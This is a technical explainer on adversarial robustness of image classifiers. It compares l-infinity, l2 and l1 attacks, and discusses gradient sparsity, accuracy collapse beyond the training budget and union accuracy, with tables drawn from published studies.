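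$$\tfrac12\big[L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_q$$

Training on l-infinity attacks therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradient entries, training on l2 attacks penalises the gradient's length, and training on l1 attacks penalises the largest absolute entry. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation on small CIFAR-10 networks. Training on attacks gave nearly the same accuracy, gradient size and vulnerability as adding the matching gradient penalty directly.

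Minimising each of the three penalties leads to a different gradient. Suppose images have two values, and typical images of two classes differ by 1 in the first value and 0.5 in the second. A linear classifier must give these images scores that differ by 1, with the boundary halfway between them. Its weights must therefore satisfy w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1, and minimising each penalty gives a different solution.

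| Training attack | Weights with the smallest penalty | l-infinity distance | l2 distance | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| l2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| l1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

An l-infinity attacker can change both values by the same amount, but the second value is only half as informative about the class. Using it loses more robustness than it adds, so l-infinity training sets its weight to zero. An l1 attacker does the most damage by putting the whole budget on the value with the largest weight, so l1 training makes the weights equal. Each set of weights gives the largest distance in the norm it was trained for, and the l-infinity solution has the smallest l1 distance of the three.

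Tramèr and Boneh analysed artificial data, introduced by Tsipras and colleagues, on which this conflict is total. One strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1. Each of the many weak features is mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1, but leans slightly towards the label on average. With 3,072 weak features and an average lean of 0.036, a classifier that adds them up is right about 98% of the time. Their sum averages about 111 in the direction of the label, so an l1 attacker needs a budget of about 111 to cancel it, while an l-infinity attacker needs only 0.036. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an l1 budget of 1 is enough to defeat it.

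Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do well against both attacks on this data. With an l-infinity budget of twice the average lean and an l1 budget of 2, the two error rates average at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. They caution that the data are much simpler than real images. The conflict is milder on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on both kinds of attack can keep more than 40% accuracy under each.

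### Testing the explanation on real gradients

If this account is right, l-infinity training should make the sum of the absolute gradient entries smaller and concentrate the gradient on fewer pixel values. *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) reports that the sum fell by about 98% on both datasets tested. This alone doesn't show concentration, because shrinking every entry by the same factor would also reduce the sum. Counting the entries below a fixed threshold doesn't show it either, because the same uniform shrinking would raise that count.

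The Gini index avoids it, because multiplying the whole gradient by a constant leaves the index unchanged. It is 0 if all entries have the same size and close to 1 if a few entries account for nearly everything. If k of d entries are equal and the rest are zero, the index is 1 − k/d, which gives a rough way to interpret the measurements by Chen and colleagues:

| Dataset and training | Gini index | Equivalent share of equal, nonzero entries |
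|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.530 | 47% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity attacks | 0.666 | 33% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 0.544 | 46% |
| ImageNet-100, l-infinity attacks | 0.933 | 7% |

The effect is moderate on the small CIFAR images and very large on the bigger images of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues had already reported a similar pattern in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018). They studied attributions, which estimate how much each input value contributed to a prediction. They proved that l-infinity training tends to make attributions sparse in one-layer models, and found the same effect in deep networks.

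These comparisons don't show whether l-infinity attacks are the cause, or whether any adversarial training would do the same. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against l-infinity and l2 attacks with a range of budgets and measured Hoyer sparsity, another score from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size. Sparsity rose with the budget in l-infinity training, but in l2 training it barely changed and fell slightly at larger budgets. Changing the strength of weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, also had little effect.

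Lunk and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. As the training data and the network grow and the budget shrinks towards zero, l-infinity training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average sum of absolute gradient entries plus a measure of complexity. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training rather than the usual method, but the two gave similar results in their experiments.

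Hoyer sparsity is useful here because it contains the stretch factor between the l-infinity and l2 curves. For a gradient g with d entries,

$$H = \frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

and the ratio in the numerator is the factor by which the l2 distance exceeds the l-infinity distance in the linear approximation. Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish CIFAR-10 frogs from ships. The average sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after l-infinity training. With 3,072 values, this puts the stretch factor at about 49 and 45. An image that fails at l-infinity 8/255 would then have an l2 distance of about 1.5 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, well above the reference budget of 0.5 in both. The effect is real, but in these networks it is too small to move the l2 curve much.

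The sparsity score does not determine the l1 distance, which depends on the largest gradient entries. A gradient with a low score may still contain a few very large entries. The l1 stretch factor can be anything from the l2 factor to its square. At a sparsity of 0.20, an image with an l-infinity distance of 8/255 could have an l1 distance anywhere from 1.4 to 62, if pixel limits are ignored.

Robust accuracies test this more directly. The l1 reference budget is 382.5 times the l-infinity one, so if an image survives l-infinity 8/255 but fails l1 12, the ratio of its l1 distance to its l-infinity distance must be below 382.5. Croce and Hein trained a small CIFAR-10 network on l-infinity attacks, and it had 48.1% robust accuracy at l-infinity 8/255 but 6.3% at l1 12, so at least 41.8% of the images have a ratio below 382.5. The same architecture trained on l1 attacks had 22.1% and 59.5% at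 those budgets, so at least 37.4% of its images have a ratio above 382.5. In the k-weights example, this ratio is k. The results fit the idea that l-infinity training makes a network rely on fewer pixel values than l1 training does, although a curved decision boundary could also change the ratio.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found contrary evidence. Across CIFAR-10 networks, the average l1 and l2 norms of the gradient were almost perfectly proportional, and their ratio didn't depend on the training method. They concluded that protecting against attacks in one norm also protects against attacks in others. But a change in the ratio as small as the one from 49 to 45 would be hard to see in such a comparison. The comparison also leaves out the largest gradient entry, so it provides little evidence about l1 attacks.

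Concentrated gradients also don't seem necessary for l-infinity robustness. Chen and colleagues added a term to l-infinity training that keeps the gradient pointing in a similar direction to a normally trained network's. On ImageNet-100, this lowered the Gini index from 0.933 to as little as 0.694, while accuracy under l-infinity attack fell only from 33.3% to 31.2%. When they added strong random noise to the pixels with the largest gradients, the error rate was about 70% for the unmodified l-infinity network and about 10% for the modified one. This isn't an l1 attack, but it exploits the same dependence on a few pixels. On CIFAR-100, the modification made little difference, and the unmodified l-infinity network already withstood this noise better than a normally trained network did. Concentrated gradients are therefore a plausible cause of weakness in l1, but how much they matter depends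 on the dataset.

### Where the linear account fails

Many networks use ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, used this to calculate guarantees for individual images. They apply the dual-norm formula in the region containing the image and compare the result with the distance to the region's nearest edge. If the decision boundary is closer than the edge, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. Otherwise, the calculation guarantees only that the boundary is at least as far away as the edge.

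Each region has its own gradient, so each image can have its own stretch factors, and the three curves can have different shapes. Göpfert and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that takes two values, x₁ and x₂, and has the parabola x₂ = x₁² as its boundary. They choose points that are all exactly 1 away from the parabola in l2. Here are three such points below the curve:

| Point | l-infinity distance | l2 distance | l1 distance |
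|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.43, −0.94) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| (1.21, −0.46) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

From (0, −1), the shortest route to the parabola is straight up. It changes one value by 1, so its size is 1 in all three norms. From (1.21, −0.46), the shortest l2 route is diagonal and changes both values by about 0.71, so its l-infinity size is 0.71 and its l1 size is 1.41.

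If the classifier labels all three unperturbed points correctly, its l2 accuracy stays at 100% until the budget reaches 1, then drops to zero. The other two curves fall in steps. In l-infinity, accuracy falls to 67% at 0.71, 33% at 0.94 and zero at 1. In l1, it falls to 67% at 1, 33% at 1.12 and zero at 1.41. A vertical drop in one norm can therefore correspond to a gradual decline in another, even when both measurements are correct.

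The points also fail in the opposite order, with (1.21, −0.46) failing first in l-infinity and last in l1. With a two-class linear classifier and no pixel limits, images fail in the same order in every norm. An evaluator who has saved each image's distances can rank the images in each norm and compare the rankings. If the rankings differ a lot, the curves aren't stretched copies of each other, and knowing where one curve drops is little help in predicting which images fail in another norm.

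### What l1 and l-infinity say about l2

For a linear classifier, the l1 and l-infinity distances set a minimum for the l2 distance. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \le \|w\|_\infty\,\|w\|_1$$

Since each norm of w is the absolute score divided by the matching distance, this becomes

$$d_2 \ge \sqrt{d_1\,d_\infty}$$

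For an image that survives l1 12 and l-infinity 8/255, this gives a minimum l2 radius of about 0.61, the same as the earlier argument from mixtures of perturbations. The hardest case has about 382 equal weights and the rest zero, which is where an image in the k-weights example reaches both budgets at once. The exact minimum is the radius of the largest l2 ball inside the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls, which is the set of all mixtures of points from the two balls. Croce and Hein report it as 0.6178, but their formula gives 0.6138.

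A curved boundary can pass between the two balls and come closer to the image. The parabola already breaks the linear minimum slightly: for the point (0.43, −0.94), the square root of the l1 distance times the l-infinity distance is 1.03, but the l2 distance is 1. For a classifier of any shape, surviving both balls guarantees an l2 distance of at least

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

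which gives the earlier figure of 0.22 at the CIFAR-10 reference budgets. This guarantee gets weaker as images get larger, because the attacker can spread the l1 budget more thinly over more values. At the ImageNet reference budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity and 40 in l1, it is only about 0.10. The linear minimum there is about 0.79, still far below the l2 reference budget of 3.0, so even a linear ImageNet classifier would need a separate l2 test.

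Croce and Hein tested whether networks behave more like the linear case or the general one. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained on l-infinity attacks and briefly retrained copies of it on both l-infinity and l1 attacks, with budget pairs ranging from 16/255 (l-infinity) and 6 (l1) to 4/255 and 24. The product of the two budgets was always the same, so the linear minimum stayed at about 0.61, while the general guarantee rose from about 0.12 to 0.43. The retrained networks all had similar l2 curves, which would have been far apart if the general guarantee had determined where they dropped.

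This supports the linear account, but it is a single experiment on one small architecture. All the copies started from the same network, which already had some l2 robustness, and Croce and Hein measured the curves with just one attack, FAB. Tramèr and Boneh provide further support from attacks that combine norms, for example by adding an l-infinity perturbation at half its budget to an l1 perturbation at half its own. Such mixtures give an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, and the CIFAR-10 networks were likewise about as accurate under the mixtures as when the attacker could choose the better of the two separate attacks for each image. But Tramèr and Boneh also describe data on which a nonlinear model can withstand both separate attacks but no model can withstand the mixtures, so combined attacks still need to be tested.

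## Why a model holds at small budgets and collapses at larger ones

When a model's accuracy stays high and then collapses as the budget grows, many of its test images have nearly the same smallest adversarial distance. The ten-image model in the first section had distances spread from 0 to 20, in units of 1/255. Suppose another model misclassifies two of the ten images without any attack, and its distance is 9 for six of the others and 10 for the last two.

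| Budget (units of 1/255) | Model with spread-out distances | Model with clustered distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 80% |
| 8 | 50% | 80% |
| 9 | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 0% |
| 12 | 10% | 0% |

The clustered model is 30 points ahead at a budget of 8 and 10 points behind at 9. Its average distance is 7.4, almost the same as the other model's 7.5, so the collapse can't be seen from the averages.

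Risse and colleagues illustrated how distances to a decision boundary can cluster. They plotted points from two classes and two boundaries that both separate the classes perfectly. One boundary winds between the points and stays close to all of them, so every point is robust at a budget of ε and none is robust at 2ε. The other boundary is smooth. Half the points are too close to it to be robust at ε, but the other half are far enough away to remain robust at 2ε.

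### Why training can leave boundaries just outside the budget

In adversarial training, the loss on an image depends only on perturbations within the training budget. To see what this allows, take a classifier with two classes and a training budget of 8 grey levels. Suppose its score is positive when it is right, falls by k with each grey level of the attack, and reaches zero at the image's distance d. The strongest permitted attack leaves a score of k(d − 8), and the usual cross-entropy loss is then

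$$L = \log\big(1+e^{-k(d-8)}\big)$$

| Distance d | Loss with k = 1 | Loss with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.31 | 5.01 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| 20 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |

With k at 5, moving the boundary from 7 to 9 lowers the loss by about 5, while moving it from 9 to 20 lowers it by less than 0.01. Training can also reduce the loss without moving the boundary. At a distance of 9, raising k from 1 to 5 removes nearly all of the remaining loss. Training therefore pushes strongly on boundaries inside the budget and very little on those just outside it. A real network's score doesn't fall in a straight line, but its loss also gives training little reason to move a boundary that is already just outside the budget.

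*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) analysed this for adversarial training in general. If an image's distance to the decision boundary is already larger than the training budget, training raises only a lower bound on that distance, so the distance itself may not increase.

On MNIST, the collapse may come from a threshold that Tramèr and Boneh found in the network's first layer. At a budget of 0.3, the threshold blocks the changes to every black pixel. At 0.4, the attacker can push all the black pixels 0.1 past the threshold at the same time, so many images may become vulnerable at once.

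### Where the drop appears

Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST model's accuracy had "a sharp drop shortly after" the training budget of 0.3, but they reported no such drop for their CIFAR-10 model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that an MNIST model trained in the same way had 98% accuracy on clean images, 91% at a budget of 0.3 and 15% at 0.4.

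Risse and colleagues found a milder version in 2020. They examined models trained with both adversarial training and a penalty on decision boundaries close to the training images. The training budget was 0.1 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and both curves changed slope at about that budget. They warned that a training method can score well by placing boundaries just beyond the budget, without making the model more broadly robust. But they said only that the change of slope "could be a sign of overfitting" to the budget. The two curves are suggestive, but models trained at other budgets would be needed to show that the change of slope moves with the budget.

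*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) provides part of that comparison. Durgule trained one small network design on Fashion-MNIST in three ways, then attacked all 10,000 test images with 20-step PGD from three random starting points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at l-infinity 0.1 | Accuracy at l-infinity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
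| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The model trained at 0.1 loses 13 points between 0 and 0.1, then nearly 65 between 0.1 and 0.2. The model trained at 0.2 loses only 7 points over the second interval. Fashion-MNIST itself can't be the cause of the first model's collapse, because 68.2% accuracy is clearly possible at 0.2. Perfect accuracy is impossible at that budget because 0.2 is slightly more than half the smallest distance that Risse and colleagues measured between the dataset's classes.

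The table has only two nonzero budgets, though, so it can't show whether the drop comes right after 0.1 or is spread over the whole interval. It also can't show whether the third model collapses beyond 0.2. Testing at 0.11, 0.12 and 0.15, and then at 0.22 and 0.25, would settle both questions. Durgule didn't use AutoAttack either, so the accuracies could be somewhat too high.

The attack's behaviour at 0.1 gave little warning of the collapse. On 3,000 images that each model had classified correctly before the attack, the average loss after a 20-step attack at 0.1 was 0.388 for one adversarially trained model and 0.440 for the other, although their accuracies at 0.2 differed by almost 60 points. The gradient directions were even misleading, because they were more consistent in the model that collapsed, and consistency might look like a sign of a well-behaved model. Early in the attack, the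 average cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps was 0.76 for that model, which was trained at 0.1, and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2.

### Why CIFAR-10 curves fall more gradually

CIFAR-10 models usually show no such bend. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained a network on PGD attacks at 8/255 and tested it with GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient-based attack. The network's accuracy was 81.1% on clean images, 49.0% at 8/255, 30.8% at 12/255 and 15.8% at 16/255. The table compares how quickly three models lose accuracy below and above their training budgets.

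| Model | Loss up to the training budget | Loss just after it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained at 0.3 | 2.3 points per 0.1 | 76 points per 0.1 | 33 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trained at 0.1 | 13 points per 0.1 | 65 points per 0.1 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained at 8/255 | 16 points per 4/255 | 18 points per 4/255 | 1.1 |

The CIFAR-10 model then loses another 15 points between 12/255 and 16/255, so its curve is close to a straight line. Risse and colleagues found a similar decline on CIFAR-10 with the same combination of adversarial training and boundary penalty. Their model, trained with a budget of 2/255, had an accuracy of 58% at 1/255, 37% at 4/255 and 16% at 8/255. The accuracy of a model trained with a different robust loss fell even more slowly, from 57% to 43% to 27% at the same budgets. An ordinary model of the same design had almost no accuracy left at 4/255, because ordinary training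 isn't designed to keep boundaries away from the images.

One likely reason for the difference is that distances to the decision boundary can cluster just outside the training budget only if training moves the boundary that far from most images. At their training budgets, the MNIST model still correctly classifies 93% of the images it got right without perturbation, the Fashion-MNIST model 85% and the CIFAR-10 model only 60%. The CIFAR-10 model's boundary is inside the budget for many test images and well outside it for others. This explanation fits the three curves, but they don't prove it, because the datasets and networks differ in many other ways.

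### What a larger training budget buys

If a curve collapses just beyond the training budget, the obvious response is to train at a larger one. Addepalli and colleagues report results for one architecture, with robust accuracy measured under GAMA-PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, doubling the training budget lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points but raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points at 0.1 and by almost 60 points at 0.2. The trade-off was less favourable on CIFAR-10.

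| Training method | Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 30.8% | 15.8% |
| PGD | 10/255 | 79.4% | 49.3% | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 20.2% | 10.1% |

Training with a larger budget doesn't guarantee that a model stays accurate at larger budgets. Doubling the PGD training budget makes the accuracy curve start 16 points lower but fall more slowly. The model loses 2 points at 8/255 and gains 11 at 16/255, and the two curves cross between 8/255 and 12/255. With TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, doubling the training budget lowers accuracy at every budget in the table, including the new training budget.

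A small increase in the training budget is safer. Going from 8/255 to 10/255 with PGD lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raises accuracy at 16/255 by 2.4, while accuracy at 8/255 barely changes. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such an increase. According to one of its theorems, ensuring robustness on test images generally requires a larger budget in training than in testing, because robustness on the training images doesn't fully carry over to new ones.

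That gap can widen as training continues. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting gets worse as the training budget rises to 8/255, but eases at 12/255 and 16/255. Its explanation is that models first learn features that several classes share and later forget them, and that at large budgets they learn fewer of these features, so they have less to forget. A smaller gap between the best and final versions of a model is therefore not evidence that training at the large budget went well.

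### Why large training budgets cost accuracy

One problem with training at large budgets is that perturbations can change what people see in an image while its label stays the same. Addepalli and colleagues give the example of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255 but is still labeled "frog" in training. They consider perturbations of 8/255 imperceptible on CIFAR-10, and robustness at 32/255 practically irrelevant because so many true labels change. In their examples, low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones.

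Their own method is designed to avoid the conflict. It starts training at 4/255 and gradually raises the budget to 16/255. Above 12/255, it alternates between letting the model partly change its prediction on strongly perturbed images and penalising the attack for altering an image's appearance, so that the original label still fits. The model reached 80.2% accuracy on clean images, 51.4% at 8/255, 36.0% at 12/255 and 22.7% at 16/255. Compared with ordinary PGD training at 8/255, its accuracy is less than a point lower on clean images and 7 points higher at 16/255.

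Their tests with parts of the method switched off suggest that label conflict explains only some of the cost.

| Version of the method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255, no remedy for label conflict | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Gradually rising budget, no remedy for label conflict | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |

Raising the budget gradually recovers 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and the remedy for label conflict recovers 3.1. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training on very strong attacks before the network has learned to classify well. The remedy lowers accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points, but by only 0.9 under Square Attack, which Addepalli and colleagues consider less likely to change an image's apparent class. This supports their view that some of the extra failures are on images that no longer clearly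 show the original class.

Early work on MNIST ran into the same training problem. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining Mądry and colleagues' model at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 failed above 0.3. No model can be robust at budgets of 0.5 or more, because a perturbation that large can turn any image uniformly grey. The failure at 0.4 was due to the training procedure, since *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* later made training work at that budget with a modified method.

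Ding and colleagues' analysis points to another cost. When an image's distance is smaller than the training budget, adversarial training raises only an upper bound on that distance. Raising a ceiling doesn't necessarily lift what is below it, so an oversized budget can waste effort on images that the model can't protect that far. Their alternative, max-margin adversarial training, chooses a budget for each image:

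1. Run PGD on the image, then search along the direction it found for the point where the label changes.
2. If the image is correctly classified and this distance is below a chosen maximum, adjust the network to lower the loss at that point. This pushes the boundary outwards.
3. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, train on it in the ordinary way.

Because each image's budget follows its distance to the boundary, the image keeps contributing after that distance passes a shared limit such as 8/255. Ding and colleagues found that this method gave higher average robust accuracy over a range of budgets than fixed-budget training did. The method still has a maximum distance, and images beyond it drop out of step 2, so distances could in principle cluster at that maximum instead.

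Network size also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained on PGD attacks could give every image the same label, even when ordinary training produced an accurate classifier. Larger networks lose less accuracy on clean images when trained for robustness. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows this with ImageNet models trained on l2 attacks, many of them from 2020. The models' accuracies on clean images are as follows.

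| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | l2 training budget 1 | l2 training budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 69.8% | 62.3% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 75.8% | 70.4% | 62.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | 223.4 million | 77.9% | 75.5% | 69.7% |

At the l2 reference budget of 3, the smallest network loses 16.7 points of clean accuracy and the largest loses 8.2. Larger budgets also reduce accuracy outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), models trained at 8/255 were consistently slightly less accurate on clean images than models trained at 4/255.

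### When cheap training fails at large budgets

A model can also collapse because the attack used in training was too weak. Fast adversarial training saves time by using an attack that needs little compute, often a single step. Mądry and colleagues observed that at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. At large budgets it isn't, and a network can learn to resist the one-step attack but still have no defence against PGD. Researchers call a sudden failure of this kind catastrophic overfitting.

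*SORA* (2026) compares four fast methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack whose budget appears to match the training budget.

| Method | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
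| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 43.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |

Each column contains different models, so a row doesn't show how one model's accuracy changes with the budget. SORA and N-FGSM show the usual trade of clean accuracy for robustness, and the loss of clean accuracy is still large four years after Addepalli and colleagues' tests. MultiGrad works up to 12/255 but fails completely at 16/255, where its clean accuracy rises slightly. ATAS loses its robustness between 8/255 and 12/255, while its clean accuracy barely falls. If clean accuracy falls less than expected as the training budget grows, the model may have learned to resist only its training attack.

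Some methods avoid attacks during training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) presents a training penalty that never computes a gradient with respect to the image. The PGD training it replaces needs 40 such gradients per update. On MNIST, the resulting model matched PGD-trained models at small budgets but fell behind at larger ones. All the models had clean accuracy above 99.4%, so neither clean accuracy nor a test at one small budget would have revealed this difference.

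### From the shape to the cause

An evaluator can't identify the cause of a drop from the curve alone. A model that was never adversarially trained can collapse as one that overfit to its training budget does. The support vector machine that Mahmood and colleagues tested on ballots collapsed abruptly because the filled bubbles looked so alike that its predictions for nearly all of them changed within the same range of budgets.

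A slow decline in accuracy is just as ambiguous. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a defended ImageNet-scale network whose accuracy falls slowly in l-infinity, from 76.1% at 2/255 to 58.6% at 20/255. However, the attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence, and the paper calls the results an upper bound. The weak attack may explain much of the slow decline.

Even a real collapse may be harmless if it happens at budgets the attacker can't reach. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.2, it doesn't matter that an MNIST model collapses between 0.3 and 0.4, where some perturbations change the true label anyway. A collapse at 9/255 is more worrying for a model with a reference budget of 8/255, because that budget is a convention and real attackers have no reason to respect it. Whether a collapse matters therefore depends on how firmly the application limits the attacker, which the curve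 doesn't show.

| Shape | Possible causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Steep drop just past the training budget | Boundaries that settled just outside it, or test images that are very alike | Retrain the same architecture at another budget and see whether the drop moves |
| Almost immediate fall to zero | Ordinary training, or adversarial training with an attack that was too weak | Compare accuracy under the training attack with accuracy under many-step PGD |
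| Gradual fall | Distances that really are spread out, or an attack that misses many nearby mistakes | Add stronger attacks, including one designed for the defence, and see whether the curve drops |
| Low start and slow fall | A large training budget, or a network too small for it | Train a larger network at the same budget, and the same network at a smaller one |
| Plateau at very large budgets | A failing attack, or a model that gives nearly every image the same label | Count the predicted labels on clean images, then attack with a different loss and without gradients |

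## How the choice of norm changes the verdict on a model

A model can be among the most robust in one norm and among the least in another. The table gives AutoAttack results at the reference budgets for six of the 30 models that Scionis and colleagues tested. Two of the models are by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli and use ResNet-18, a common small network design.

| Dataset | Model | Norm used in training | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
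|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, first ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, second ResNet-18 | l2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Jiang and colleagues | l1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maini and colleagues | all three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| ImageNet | Chen and Lee | l-infinity | 45.2% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
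| ImageNet | Debenedetti and colleagues | l-infinity | 46.0% | 27.5% | 36.0% |

The first ResNet-18 leads the second by 13.5 points in l-infinity but trails it by 11.4 points in l2 and 37.8 in l1. Someone who tested only l-infinity would choose the first model and probably wouldn't notice that it fails on about 95% of images in l1.

### Which differences come from the training norm

The two ResNet-18s are close to a controlled comparison, but Scionis and colleagues don't state whether both were trained on the same data. Croce and Hein's single-norm CIFAR-10 networks allow a stricter test, because they share a ResNet-18 design and differ only in the training attacks. The network trained on l-infinity attacks had higher robust accuracy than the l2-trained one in l-infinity (48.1% to 27.3%), but lower in l2 (59.7% to 68.7%) and l1 (6.3% to 25.3%). Two models that differ only in their training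 norm can therefore change order when the test norm changes.

The other rows of the table differ in more ways. Jiang and colleagues' model, trained on l1 alone, does at least as well in every norm as Maini and colleagues' model, trained on all three. But Jiang and colleagues' model is several years newer and was trained with a different method, so the comparison doesn't show that training on l1 alone is better.

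The ImageNet models are less than a point apart in l-infinity but 27 points apart in l1, although both were trained on l-infinity attacks. Architecture may be part of the reason. Debenedetti and colleagues use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, whereas a ResNet is a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-50 and a small transformer that Bai and colleagues had trained on l-infinity attacks. The two models had similar robust accuracy in l-infinity, 36.7% for the ResNet and 35.6% for the transformer, but at an l2 budget of 2 the ResNet's was 15.6% and the transformer's was 40.1%.

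A CIFAR-10 experiment supports this. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained convolutional networks and transformers on l-infinity attacks. With the same standard optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters, a ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against l-infinity attacks and 8.1% against l1 attacks, while a ViT-B transformer had 31.0% and 32.6%. So l-infinity training doesn't always lead to the near-total l1 failure seen in convolutional networks, which may rely on too few pixel values. However, the transformer was much less accurate on clean images (64.7% against 78.6%), and the two networks needed different learning rates.

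### Union accuracy

An attacker who isn't tied to one norm can pick whichever works on a given image. Union accuracy measures robustness to this attacker. It is the share of images that withstand the attacks in all the tested norms, each at its own budget:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,d_{\infty,i}>\varepsilon_\infty,\; d_{2,i}>\varepsilon_2,\; d_{1,i}>\varepsilon_1\,\big]$$

Each d is image i's smallest adversarial distance in the norm shown. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest of the three separate accuracies, so it is at most 5.3% for the first ResNet-18 and 43.1% for the second.

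The exact union accuracy depends on which images fail under each norm. Suppose a model withstands l-infinity attacks on five of ten images and l1 attacks on five. Its union accuracy over these two norms is 50% if they are the same five images and zero if the two sets don't overlap. An evaluator therefore needs the result for each image, and can save time by testing each new norm only on the images that survived the previous one.

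Images that withstand attacks in one norm tend to withstand attacks in the others. Croce and Hein's l2-trained ResNet-18 had 88.9% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 27.3% in l-infinity and 25.3% in l1. If l-infinity and l1 failures were independent among the correctly classified images, only about 8% of all images would withstand both attacks. The measured union accuracy was 20.9%, even with l2 attacks included. Tramèr and Boneh saw similar overlap and suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly under any type of perturbation.

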